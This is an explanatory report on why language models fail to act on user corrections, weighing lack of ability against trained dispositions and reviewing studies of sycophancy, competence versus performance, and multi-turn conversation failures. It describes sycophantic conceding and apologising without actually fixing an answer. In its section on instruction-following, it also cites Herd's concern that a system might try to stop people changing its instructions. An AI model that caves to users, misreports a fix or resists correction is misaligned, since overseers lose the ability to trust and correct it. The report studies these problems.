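# Why language models fail to take correction: lack of ability or trained disposition

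## How a user's correction can fail

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce more text, and it writes the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users often have to correct these replies. A correction is a message saying that the model's last answer, or its reading of the task, was wrong, and it may or may not say how. Sometimes the next answer is no better. The model may lack the ability to use the correction, or it may have the ability but also a trained disposition to respond in some other way.

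In an invented example, a shop manager gives a model a list of thirty deliveries, with their order and arrival dates, and asks for a table sorted by arrival date. The model returns a table sorted by order date. The manager replies, "No, that's the wrong date." The model apologises and sends a second table, still sorted by order date.

Several faults could produce that second table. In a long conversation, the words "by arrival date" may be too far back for the model to use, which leaves it with no instruction to check the table or the complaint against. Or the model can still use the request but misreads the objection. It takes "wrong date" to mean a copying error, compares every entry with the list, finds them all accurate and leaves the rows in the same order. Even if the model has the request and reads the objection correctly, training may have favoured replies that apologise, so it apologises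 without re-sorting the table. Or it may have settled on order date at the start, and one short objection is not enough to change that reading.

The manager cannot tell from the table which of these happened, and the remedies differ. Repeating the whole request would help if a message was lost, and writing "sort by the day the goods reached us" would help if the model misread the objection. It is less clear whether either would help if the model apologized without fixing the table or kept to its first reading, because in those cases it already had the information it needed.

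A model's concession is poor evidence that it has changed its answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice exam questions and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" On a general-knowledge set, OLMo-2 7B, one of these models, opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it gave up only a fifth of its right answers and corrected a third of its wrong ones.

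Misunderstandings like the manager's are common. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai and found that something impeded the user's progress in about half of them. The most common pattern, in 42% of these troubled conversations, was a vague request that the model misinterpreted. Users corrected the model directly or supplied what it lacked in about half of the troubled conversations. Of those, 62% ended productively, and the rest ended badly or with mixed results. The percentages are rough because a language model did the labelling, and the team tuned its instructions on only ten sampled conversations per attribute before a wider trial.

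### What the model works from

A language model by itself keeps no memory of a chat. For each reply, the software gives it the conversation so far, and the model works from that text and from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the manager's first message falls outside the window, the model has no access to it unless the software puts it back. Even when the message is inside the window, the model may use it badly if the text is long.

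In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a manager asks, so developers then train it on requests paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. Preference training then rewards answers that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF within a wider family of methods, some of which skip the reward model and learn from the comparisons directly. Preference training depends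 on what raters notice, so if they like a gracious apology and never check the delivery table's sort order, it will favour the apology.

Increasing scale means using more parameters, training data or computation while keeping the training recipe fixed. A new generation of models usually changes the recipe too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, although more computing power in initial training still helps. So if next year's chatbot sorts the deliveries properly at the second attempt, that alone does not show that scale made the difference. This matters for the argument that only failures of ability should shrink with scale.

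### Four outcomes and two rates

The manager could also be the one who is mistaken. Suppose the first table was correctly sorted by arrival date and the manager, in a hurry, looked down the wrong column. A good reply would now keep the rows where they are and point out the right column, and a model that obligingly re-sorted the table would make it worse. A correction failure can therefore consist in changing too much as well as too little. Crossing the first answer with the answer after the objection gives four outcomes, much as Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, sorts them:

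| First answer | Right after the objection | Wrong after the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The model keeps a right answer | The model drops a right answer |
| Wrong | The model mends a wrong answer | The model is still wrong |

Two rates follow. The cave rate is the share of right answers that become wrong after a user objects. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that become right after a user objects (Lee calls it the correction rate). They have different denominators, so neither can be read off the other, and their combined effect depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Write *a* for the share of first answers that were right, *k* for the cave rate and *r* for the repair rate. An objection then changes accuracy by

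(1 − *a*)*r* − *ak*

and it helps on balance only when *a* is below *r*/(*r* + *k*).

Lee's figures for Qwen3-4B show how this works. The model first answered 66 of every 100 questions correctly. After the challenge, it gave up the right answer on 13.6% of those, a loss of about 9, and corrected 43.2% of the other 34, a gain of nearly 15, so accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Its break-even accuracy was about 76%. On a set of science questions, OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6%, above its own break-even accuracy of 74.2%, and its accuracy fell by an estimated 1.2 points, a change small enough to be chance. The same tendencies can look helpful on a hard set of questions and harmful on an easy one, because on an easy set the model has more right answers to lose.

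Either rate alone can mislead. When Lee made OLMo-2 7B answer the challenge at once, with no room to reason, its cave rate was zero, but so was its repair rate, because it never changed an answer. The rates also depend on the test conditions. Qwen3-4B repaired only 12.3% of its wrong answers when Lee cut its replies off at 96 tokens instead of 1,024.

The "still wrong" cell includes both repeated errors and new ones. The second delivery table might still be sorted by order date, or it might now be sorted by supplier, which at least shows that the objection had some effect. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) counted the two separately on school-style maths problems. After a follow-up question, GPT-4o repeated its old wrong answer to solvable problems more than 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 57–59% of cases and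 gave a new wrong answer in 20–29%, but these shares are based on only about fifty problems because it made so few mistakes initially.

Researchers disagree on which outcomes count as a fault. Sycophancy usually means agreeing with or yielding to a user more than the evidence warrants. The benchmark SycEval, as *FIGS* (2026) points out, uses the word for any change in correctness after a challenge, so a model that corrects a wrong answer raises its overall sycophancy score. SycEval also reports changes toward and away from the correct answer separately, and those are the figures to use.

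### Why the cause matters

Some plans for keeping advanced AI safe depend on people being able to correct it. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd (2025) expects developers to make their first artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) follow instructions. Herd thinks this is more likely to go well than giving it human values from the outset, because people would stay in control and could correct the system's mistakes. They could instruct it to "do what I mean and check", which means working out what the person intended, predicting what a major request would lead to, and confirming before acting. With the delivery list, such a system would say that it was about to sort by order date, and the manager would catch the mistake before it made the table. Herd concedes that checking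 is not foolproof and describes other problems with the plan. A system focused on completing its latest instruction might try to stop anyone from changing that instruction. Herd's remedy is a ranked list of standing orders with shutdown at the top, though Herd says this feels like "a clumsy hack". Outsiders may trick the system into obeying them, and its rightful owners may give foolish or malicious orders. Developers also train models for other aims, such as refusing harmful requests, and a system that learns from experience could resolve conflicts between these aims and following instructions in ways that are hard to predict.

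The delivery case matters because the plan requires corrections to take effect. It is not a small-scale version of Herd's worry about changed instructions, since a chatbot that gets a table wrong twice is not resisting anyone. If corrections fail because models lose track of what people said, better models may make the plan feasible. A trained habit of apologising and carrying on would be worse, because a supervisor could believe that a correction had worked when it had not.

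Current systems do little to check that they have understood the user, so users catch most misunderstandings themselves, after the system has acted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands. In the sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users pushed back after roughly 46% of their prompts. The gap is wide, though the developers had all opted in to public logging and may not be typical.

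### What most experiments test

The delivery case also differs from most of the evidence. In a typical experiment, researchers ask the model a factual question with a known answer, then object to its reply without giving a reason. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses eleven such objections on exam questions, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Try again." Some invoke an expert or a textbook, but none identifies the mistake. SycEval uses maths and medical questions, and *FIGS* describes its rebuttals as "templated and low-context".

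People correcting a real misunderstanding tend to clarify their request rather than ask "Are you sure?" *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) reproduces messages that students sent after ChatGPT misread them, including "no i mean without using boolean" and a request to keep the whole essay but cut it by about 300 words. Linguists call this third-position repair. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes how one party makes a request, the other's response shows how they understood it, and the first party can then correct any misunderstanding before the conversation builds on it. There is little research on how language models handle such messages. *Repairs in a Block World* (2024) described them as largely neglected in language-processing research, and two years later Lachenmaier and colleagues still found little work on them. Their own study also used maths problems and "Are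 you sure?", because maths gives a clear standard of correctness.

The right response depends on the kind of correction. When a user disputes a fact, the user may well be wrong, and a bare objection adds hardly any evidence, so the model should recheck its answer and keep it if it holds up. When a user says "that's not what I meant", the user is the authority, and the model should usually give way. A low rate of giving way on exam questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to the manager.

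Whether a correction works also depends on how much information it contains. Tran took 81 trivia errors that Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated once when asked again. Asking again after that fixed two of them and starting a new chat fixed none, while stating the correct answer fixed 75–95%, depending on the phrasing. (Lee's much higher repair rates after a bare challenge came from multiple-choice questions with four options and room to reason.) But a model can get credit in Tran's test by copying the answer it has just read. The manager's correction, however clear, would not contain the finished table, so the model would still have to do the sorting.

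A few studies come closer to the delivery case. In *Exploring Conversational Adaptability*, Chen and Huang (2025) edited some 8,000 booking and tourism dialogues so that the user asked for one thing, such as a college to visit, then said something like "In fact" and asked for a park instead. Later in the conversation, they asked the model what the user wanted. GPT-4 gave the updated request 58% of the time and GPT-3.5 67%. When the user explicitly withdrew the old request and the chatbot's reply included a scripted acknowledgement, the figures rose to 70% and 74%. These models date from early 2024, so the figures are out of date. The user was also revising a request that the model had understood, which is easier to signal than a misreading.

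Baumann and colleagues highlight a real coding session in which an agent repeatedly changed the wrong animation parameter in a program despite the user's corrections, and made its edits without verifying its assumptions. The log of a failed session isn't enough to tell whether the agent was unable to work out which parameter the user meant, or was able to but stuck with its first guess.

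## What counts as a lack of ability and what counts as a disposition

Judging whether that agent could have found the right parameter means inferring a capacity from behaviour that did not display it. Psychologists and linguists have the same problem with people. They separate competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate it with a student who passes an exam by cheating, without the competence it tests for, and an anxious student who fails despite having it. They then define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions, so that the distinction does not depend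 on a human notion of knowledge.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models in one direction only. Researchers readily suspect that a good score hides a lack of competence, but they tend to take a bad score at face value, even though the test may have been unfair. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

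Models can also fail because they do too little computation before answering. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, repeats an internal step as many times as the tester allows before it answers. In one test, it was given a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" for the blank after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. A third obstacle is interference inside the network. Some networks trained on a simple form of arithmetic had already developed a general method, but leftover memorised answers still caused errors on new sums.

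The same reasoning applies to corrections. Lee's Qwen3-4B repaired far fewer wrong answers when its replies had to be very short, so the length limit was hiding an ability the model had. A habit of apologising could interfere with re-sorting a table much as the memorised answers interfered with the arithmetic. On Millière and Rathkopf's account, failures caused by the length limit or the habit would both be failures of performance, though only the habit is a disposition of the model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), states that neither one success nor one failure is enough to show whether a capacity is present. It also cites Chaz Firestone's 2020 argument that comparisons between people and machines should respect the distinction between competence and performance.

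### Katzir's objection

Some linguists deny that the distinction applies to language models. People stumble over "The mouse the cat the dog the bee stung bit chased ran" even though they know the grammar, and the usual explanation is that they run out of working memory. In the lecture *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, Katzir (2026) saw no evidence of such difficulty in language models and concluded that "their errors are competence errors". Katzir was arguing against the idea that these models explain human language, and did not discuss corrections. But if the conclusion holds generally, every failure to take correction is due to a lack of ability rather than a disposition.

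Katzir made the same argument in 2023, and *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) reconstructs the reasoning. The model's design, its parameters and the preceding text determine the probability of each possible next word, and the model computes those probabilities every time. A person who misreads a sentence may get it right on a second look, but extra time does not help the model. One of Katzir's examples was in effect a failed correction. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, could not say who had done what in a nested sentence about a mouse, a cat and a dog. When Katzir told it to think a bit longer and answer again, it repeated that the sentence made no sense.

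Hu and Levy reply that a model's competence could be the information in its probabilities, and its performance could be its output when prompted. They tested three Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. For a pair such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", they checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability, then prompted it to choose the one that was better English. Across four kinds of task, reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The two methods also agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction. A wrong answer to a question about grammar is therefore not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the grammar. The models are old, and Hu and Levy gave them no worked examples, though such examples might have narrowed the gap.

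Later work has undermined the claim that extra time is useless. Millière and Rathkopf cite work in which models did better on hard maths and science problems when they could write more reasoning before answering. Katzir could respond that the written reasoning is new input, so the model is answering a different prompt. That response does not work for Huginn-0125, because its input sentence stayed the same and only the number of internal steps changed.

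To apply Hu and Levy's proposal to corrections, one could compare the probabilities that a model gives to a properly sorted second table and to a badly sorted one. A neutral prompt, which asks the same question without any user opinion or objection, gives a fairer measure of ability, because probabilities measured after the manager's complaint already include any tendency to apologise and carry on.

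Katzir is still right that a model given the same parameters, text and settings will produce the same probabilities. Saying that it could have done better means that it would have done better if something had been different, and it is hard to decide which differences to allow.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In philosophy, a disposition, such as the fragility of a glass, is a lasting condition that makes some behaviour possible, whether or not the behaviour ever happens. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) notes that "capacity", "ability" and "propensity" can all convey the same idea. Some philosophers analyse abilities as dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) quotes Michael Fara's version, on which someone has the ability to do a thing in certain circumstances if they are disposed to do it when they try in those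 circumstances. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this approach to AI. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they do not assume that models are agents.

If abilities are themselves dispositions, "ability or disposition?" is a loose way to put the question. The useful contrast is between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A correction failure is a failure of ability if the model could not have done better, even when prompted well. It is dispositional if the model could have done better but has a stable tendency to respond otherwise. In that case the ability is present but doesn't show, like the fragility in the philosophers' stock example of a glass stuffed with styrofoam packaging, which is still fragile although the packaging stops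 it from breaking when struck.

Some failures fit neither description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes general from specific ability with the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. The player has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve now. A model is in much the same position when a tester cuts its replies short, or when the software drops the manager's first message before the model receives it. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture, and they count the surrounding software as part of the test conditions. On that view, the dropped message is a fault in the chatbot as a product and is not evidence about what the model can do.

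A very strong disposition is harder to classify. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone so averse to red sweets, perhaps because they resemble drops of blood, that they are "utterly unable to touch one". They would take one if they chose to, but they cannot choose to. According to the encyclopedia, a psychological obstacle can remove an ability just as an external one can. If no prompt could stop a model from apologising and moving on, knowing that it had the skill to sort the table would not help the manager. But a researcher who could remove the habit with a little training would still have good reason to call it a disposition.

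### Barnes's definition

Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, offered a definition in 2021 that allows for that kind of training. Barnes and colleagues had used it for Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Under this definition, a model that outputs B when the user would prefer A is misaligned if it could have output A and can tell situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B. This would cover a model that gives a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly in another context, even if the model has no hostile aim.

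Barnes then gives two conditions, either of which is enough to call a model capable of a task X. The first is that someone can get the model to do X through elicitation, which means using a technique that brings out what is already there instead of adding to it. The technique might be a better prompt, fine-tuning (further training) on much less data than pretraining used, or a direct change to the model's internals. The second is that the model can do some other task Y that we know requires it to do X.

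When Barnes posted the definition on an online forum, a commenter doubted that anyone could apply the second condition without looking inside the model. A model that correctly names the fifth delivery to arrive seems to have sorted the list, but it may have found the answer another way. Barnes agreed that the condition requires assumptions about what happens inside the model, and hoped that approximately meeting it would be enough in practice.

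These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so they can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) makes the same point about prompts, noting that another might work when one fails. It therefore uses an optimiser to search for prompts made of strings of numbers instead of words. This makes missing an ability less likely, but a conclusion that the model lacks it still depends on how thorough the search was.

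### Three questions about a correction

Under this definition, a model's failure to take a correction is a lack of ability if the model could not parse the correction, could not produce the revised answer, or could not tell that a revision was wanted. The failure is dispositional if the model could do all three but has a stable tendency to reply in some other way. Sycophancy scores alone don't distinguish the two, which is why some tests measure sycophancy in combination with competence.

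In the delivery case, the model can parse the correction if it can explain that "wrong date" refers to the sort order. It can produce the revised answer if it sorts the list correctly when a neutral prompt asks for arrival order from the start. Testing the third question requires many conversations, including some in which the manager has read the wrong column, to see whether the model can pick out the tables that need changing. A manager who has read the wrong column asks for a change they would not want if they knew the facts, so "wanted" has to mean what the user would want if informed.

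The third question is separate from the second because a model that can do either of two things may still be unable to choose the right one. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that anyone can pick a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, but nobody can reliably pick a red one, or a black one, on request. Similarly, a model may sometimes keep its table and sometimes re-sort it without being able to match its choice to the manager's complaint.

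Another commenter on the forum objected that Barnes's definition fails whether A and B are exact outputs or general properties. If they are exact outputs, such as two particular pieces of code, the definition requires the model to be capable of producing precisely that A and of recognising when the user wants precisely that A, which is too narrow to be much use. If they are general properties, such as "working code" and "buggy code", users prefer working code only if all else is equal. They may also want the code to be short, clear and free of profanity, and a model might be able to write working code only by making it worse in other ways. To call the model misaligned, one would have to know that it could do better on everything the user cares about, taken together, and that it understands how the user weighs one thing against another.

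Barnes replied that A and B were meant as properties and accepted that the definition assumes all else is equal, but did not expect this to change many conclusions about current models. Ideally, A would be the answer the user considers best and B would be every worse answer, but Barnes thought narrower categories were easier to analyse in practice. Barnes also warned against judging the ability to tell situations apart from single examples, because even a model that guesses at random will get some right.

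The objection is correct, but it is less serious for corrections than for requests in general. A clear correction names one fault and leaves everything else in place, so A can be "the same table, sorted by arrival date". If the model could sort thirty rows only by dropping the supplier column, the wrongly sorted table may have been the best it could do, and it would be unfair to call the failure a disposition. Harding and Sharadin say that any test of a capability must specify what counts as success, and here the tester can require the right order, all thirty rows and no lost columns. The objection is more serious for a vague complaint such as "this isn't what I wanted", because the tester has much less information about what would count as success.

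### Hard cases

Sometimes a model gets the task right only after a hint. Barnes would count a reworded prompt as evidence of existing ability if it adds no information about the task, which Barnes equates with not helping a person do better. These tests can give different results. The word "Wait", which can lead a model to correct its own mistake, contains no information about the task, but it might well make a careless person look again. The amount of information is the better guide. "Sort by the day the goods reached us" gives the model information that "No, that's the wrong date" did not. If the model succeeds only after the longer message, it could produce the table but may not have been able to understand the original correction.

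Researchers also disagree on how much help a model can get before the help counts as teaching it the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if it can be brought out by prompting or by steering (adding or removing a direction in the model's internal activations), and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Barnes allows a small amount of fine-tuning, so a model that handles corrections well only after a short course of training might count as capable for Barnes but not under *The Master Key Hypothesis*. Barnes admitted to having no precise definition of a small amount. It would help to test whether training on one kind of correction improves how a model handles others. If training on corrections about hotel bookings also improved how it handled corrections about sorting deliveries, that would suggest the model already had the ability to sort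 them, since the training could hardly have taught it that.

A model may also manage every step of a correction separately but fail when it has to do them together. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, provides a way to measure this. It scores a model on a task when the model has to work out the prerequisites itself, when the tester supplies them correctly, and when the tester supplies false ones. If the model sorts the table properly when told exactly what the manager meant, but not when it has to work that out from the complaint, then it can sort the table but fails either at interpreting the complaint or at combining the two steps.

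If no elicitation gets the model through the whole sequence, the failure is one of ability, because the manager needed the whole sequence. The three questions can therefore mislead a tester who asks them only one at a time. The case is less clear if the model succeeds once someone tells it to write down the fault before fixing it. That instruction contains no information about deliveries, so by Barnes's test the model already had the ability, and its tendency to start a new table before identifying the fault looks like a disposition, though possibly one that nobody deliberately trained.

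A model can also get an answer right by luck, without having the ability. Kenny's example was a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once and cannot do it again. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) rules out such flukes by using *P*(*q*), the probability that a model solves task *q*. The task is within the model's reliable ability if *P*(*q*) is at least some threshold *δ*, and practically impossible for it if *P*(*q*) is close to zero. Between the two, results vary from one attempt to the next. The mathematics does not determine how high *δ* should be, and a manager who needs the table today may want it higher than a researcher looking for signs of an ability.

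On multiple-choice questions, we can calculate how often a model would correct its errors by luck. Suppose that a model challenged on a four-option question switches with probability *s* to one of the other three options at random, whether or not its first answer was right. Its cave rate will be *s* and its repair rate *s*/3. For Lee's Qwen3-4B, the cave rate of 13.6% would then imply a repair rate of about 4.5%, far below the actual 43.2%. Even a model that switched on every wrong answer and no right ones would repair only a third of its errors by guessing. Qwen3-4B was therefore often finding the right answer rather than guessing it, so it had the ability to answer many of the questions it first got wrong.

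A single failed correction may be bad luck, so it is weak evidence of either a lack of ability or a disposition. A good golfer can miss an easy putt without having lost the ability to make it or having a tendency to miss. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) advises against treating a single failed item as a capability failure, since the cause may be unstable generation, an ambiguous question or a fault in how the software read the answer. One failure doesn't establish a disposition either, because a disposition has to be stable.

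The last hard case is a habit that didn't come from training with rewards. Because pretraining teaches a model to continue text, one badly sorted table in a conversation may make another more likely. Barnes proposed a similar experiment, based on the earlier work with Codex, that would put common misconceptions into the prompt of a trivia quiz and test whether the model's answers get worse. If they do, and the model answers correctly without the misconceptions, it had the knowledge but tended not to use it.

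Barnes's definition would count this as misalignment, provided the model could also tell that the user wanted the truth, because the definition depends on what the model can do, not on where the tendency came from. Such a failure is dispositional even if preference training played no part in it. Blaming preference training would require further evidence, such as comparing the same model before and after that training. The source of the habit also affects the remedy. Teaching human raters to stop rewarding empty apologies would do little about a habit the model picked up from the web.

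## Failures of ability: losing track of the conversation and misreading feedback

A model with no bad habits could still fail to use the manager's correction, because using it takes several steps. The model has to find the original request, which may be many messages back, and link "wrong date" to the order of the rows. Then it has to drop the version sorted by order date, even though that version is still in the conversation and more recent than the request. It also has to leave everything else unchanged.

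The wording of a correction affects how easily a model can link it to the right part of the conversation. In Chen and Huang's edited dialogues, GPT-3.5's score fell from 67% to 47% when the user gave only the new word ("In fact, park.") instead of repeating the whole sentence. When the user also named the request they were withdrawing, GPT-3.5 scored almost as well with the short form (71%) as with the long one (74%), though the scripted acknowledgement may have helped.

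### Requests that arrive in pieces

The best-known evidence that models lose track of conversations comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into several short messages. The instructions covered six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. In one maths problem, it first asked, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", then added in separate messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

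Each of fifteen models ran ten times on every instruction. On average, scores were 39% lower when the models received the instruction in parts than when they received it all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, fell from 97% to 44% on the database task. The two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did no better than the rest.

Splitting an instruction also rewords it, which might have caused the drop. To check, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. Models then kept 95.1% of their original score, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several messages. Rewording accounts for a little more of the loss in three of the smaller models, which kept only 86–92%.

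In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two messages were enough to cause the problem. The models had no such trouble translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. New sentences in a document don't change the translation of earlier ones, whereas a new condition in a maths problem can change the whole answer.

The simulated user in these conversations never says that the model is wrong, so this is not a direct test of corrections. But on four of the six tasks, models usually attempted a full answer after the first message, when they had to guess most of the details. Each later message then worked as an unannounced correction to that answer. People who notice a wrong guess may object to it outright, which could be easier for a model to use.

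### Best runs and worst runs

The average score hides an important difference between a model that can no longer do a task and one that does it only sometimes. Laban and colleagues separated the two by looking at the spread of scores over the ten runs of each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of those scores, roughly the model's best performance. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th percentile and the 10th:

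*A* = P₉₀(*S*)  and  *U* = P₉₀(*S*) − P₁₀(*S*)

They illustrate this with an imaginary model that gets ten instructions, ten times each. When the instructions arrive whole, it always solves nine of them and never solves the tenth, so its average is 90%, its aptitude is 90 and its unreliability is 0. Suppose its average falls to 60% when the instructions arrive in pieces. It might now always solve six instructions and never solve the other four, which lowers its aptitude to 60 and leaves its unreliability at 0. Or it might solve the same nine instructions as before, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten, which leaves its aptitude at 90 and raises its unreliability to 90.

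The real results were much closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. For a given instruction, the best and worst runs were typically about 50 points apart. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choices, to zero for both the model and the simulated user did not solve this. GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points when instructions came in pieces, compared with 2.8 points when they were given whole, probably because one different word early in a conversation can change everything after it.

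The aptitude scores don't establish that the models kept their ability and only became erratic, because aptitude is a generous measure. On a task that a model either passes or fails, about two successes in ten runs are enough for a perfect score.

### Where the conversations go wrong

Laban and colleagues identified four likely causes in the conversation logs, one of which is that models answer too early. On the code and maths tasks, models had an average score of 31% when they made their first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64% when they waited until the last fifth. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the problems, since a model may guess sooner on some kinds than on others.

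Models also built on their earlier wrong attempts instead of starting over. The correct programs they eventually produced were 27% longer than those they wrote when given the whole instruction at once, which suggests that code from earlier guesses was still in them. Models also tended to lose information from the middle of a conversation. In the summary task, where the user supplied new documents with each message, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to the newest documents and only 8% to those from the second or third message.

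The fourth cause is long replies. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10–50% better than those with the longest. The compared runs used the same model and the same instruction, so harder problems cannot explain the difference. Laban and colleagues suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user asked for.

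Repeating the whole request at the end of the conversation raised GPT-4o's score on four tasks from 59% to 77%. The model had scored 91% when given the same pieces of the request in a list, with no conversation before it. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, the earlier messages probably still lowered its score.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's own replies cause it to do worse when a request comes in pieces. They first repeated the split-instruction test on five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and all five still did worse. Then they replayed the finished conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Filler as long as the original replies worked about as well, so the gain did not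 come from shortening the conversation.

The effect was larger in some conversations than the average suggests. Li and colleagues selected 157 conversations on pass-or-fail tasks where the model had failed, even though it had succeeded when given the whole instruction. They replaced one reply at a time, and in 48% of these conversations at least one replacement turned the failure into a success. They tried about six replacements per conversation, so luck must account for some of these reversals. In a check on one model, Qwen3-14B, the edits helped more than rerunning the conversation. A single bad reply can therefore cause a model to fail, but removing all of its past replies is not a general fix.

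### A mismatch of intent?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that models do badly in these tests but deny that they lack capability. They divide the task into working out what the user wants and then doing it. If *C* is the conversation, *I* a possible intention and *R* the response, then

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) · P(*I* | *C*)

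where the sum runs over all the things the user might want. Suppose a model sorts the deliveries correctly 95% of the time when it knows which date the manager means, but picks the right date from the conversation only half the time. It will produce the right table in about 48% of cases, although there is little wrong with its sorting.

Liu and colleagues argue that when users leave things out, the model fills the gaps with what an average user would want. They think a larger model would only learn the average user better, so scale cannot solve the problem. They also regard early guessing as a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive answers.

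Their remedy is a second language model, the mediator, which reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The model doing the task, which they call the assistant, works from that request. To guide the mediator, another component compares failed conversations with whole instructions that succeeded and writes a short list of rules. It needed only five examples from each task. The average scores on code, database, tool-use and maths tasks were:

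| Model | Whole request | Request in pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(GPT-5.2's four task scores for whole requests actually average about 91%.) The mediator recovered more than half of the loss in each case. On GPT-4o-mini, a memory system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation reached only 56.5%, and a plain summary reached 54.7%. Turning the facts into a clear request evidently helped much more than just making them available.

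These results are good evidence that interpretation is a large part of the problem, but they do not support the claim about missing information. By the end of each test conversation, the user has supplied every piece of the instruction, and Laban and colleagues' bulleted list shows that these pieces are nearly always sufficient. The mediator's rules also contain little about any particular user's habits. One example is to gather the details that the user gave across the whole conversation and ignore the AI's responses. This is advice on how to read a conversation properly, and a better model might not need it.

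The argument about scale also relies on a misreading. In Laban and colleagues' results, models lose about 39% of their performance and keep roughly 60%, but Liu and colleagues report the 60% as the loss for models of all sizes. They are right that the loss is similar across models. However, the fifteen models come from different developers, so the similarity does not show what would happen if one developer scaled up a single training recipe.

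Most of the disagreement is about the word "ability". Both papers find that models can do the tasks when they get the whole request at once, and Laban and colleagues attribute most of the drop to unreliability. Liu and colleagues use "capability" to mean only the ability to carry out a clear request. This report also counts an inability to understand the correction as a failure of ability.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) suggests that some better models can avoid the problem without a mediator. It tested systems that look up documents before answering, again with questions spread over a conversation. Some systems did worse as soon as the question was reworded as clues, and others found the right evidence but failed to use it across messages. But at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

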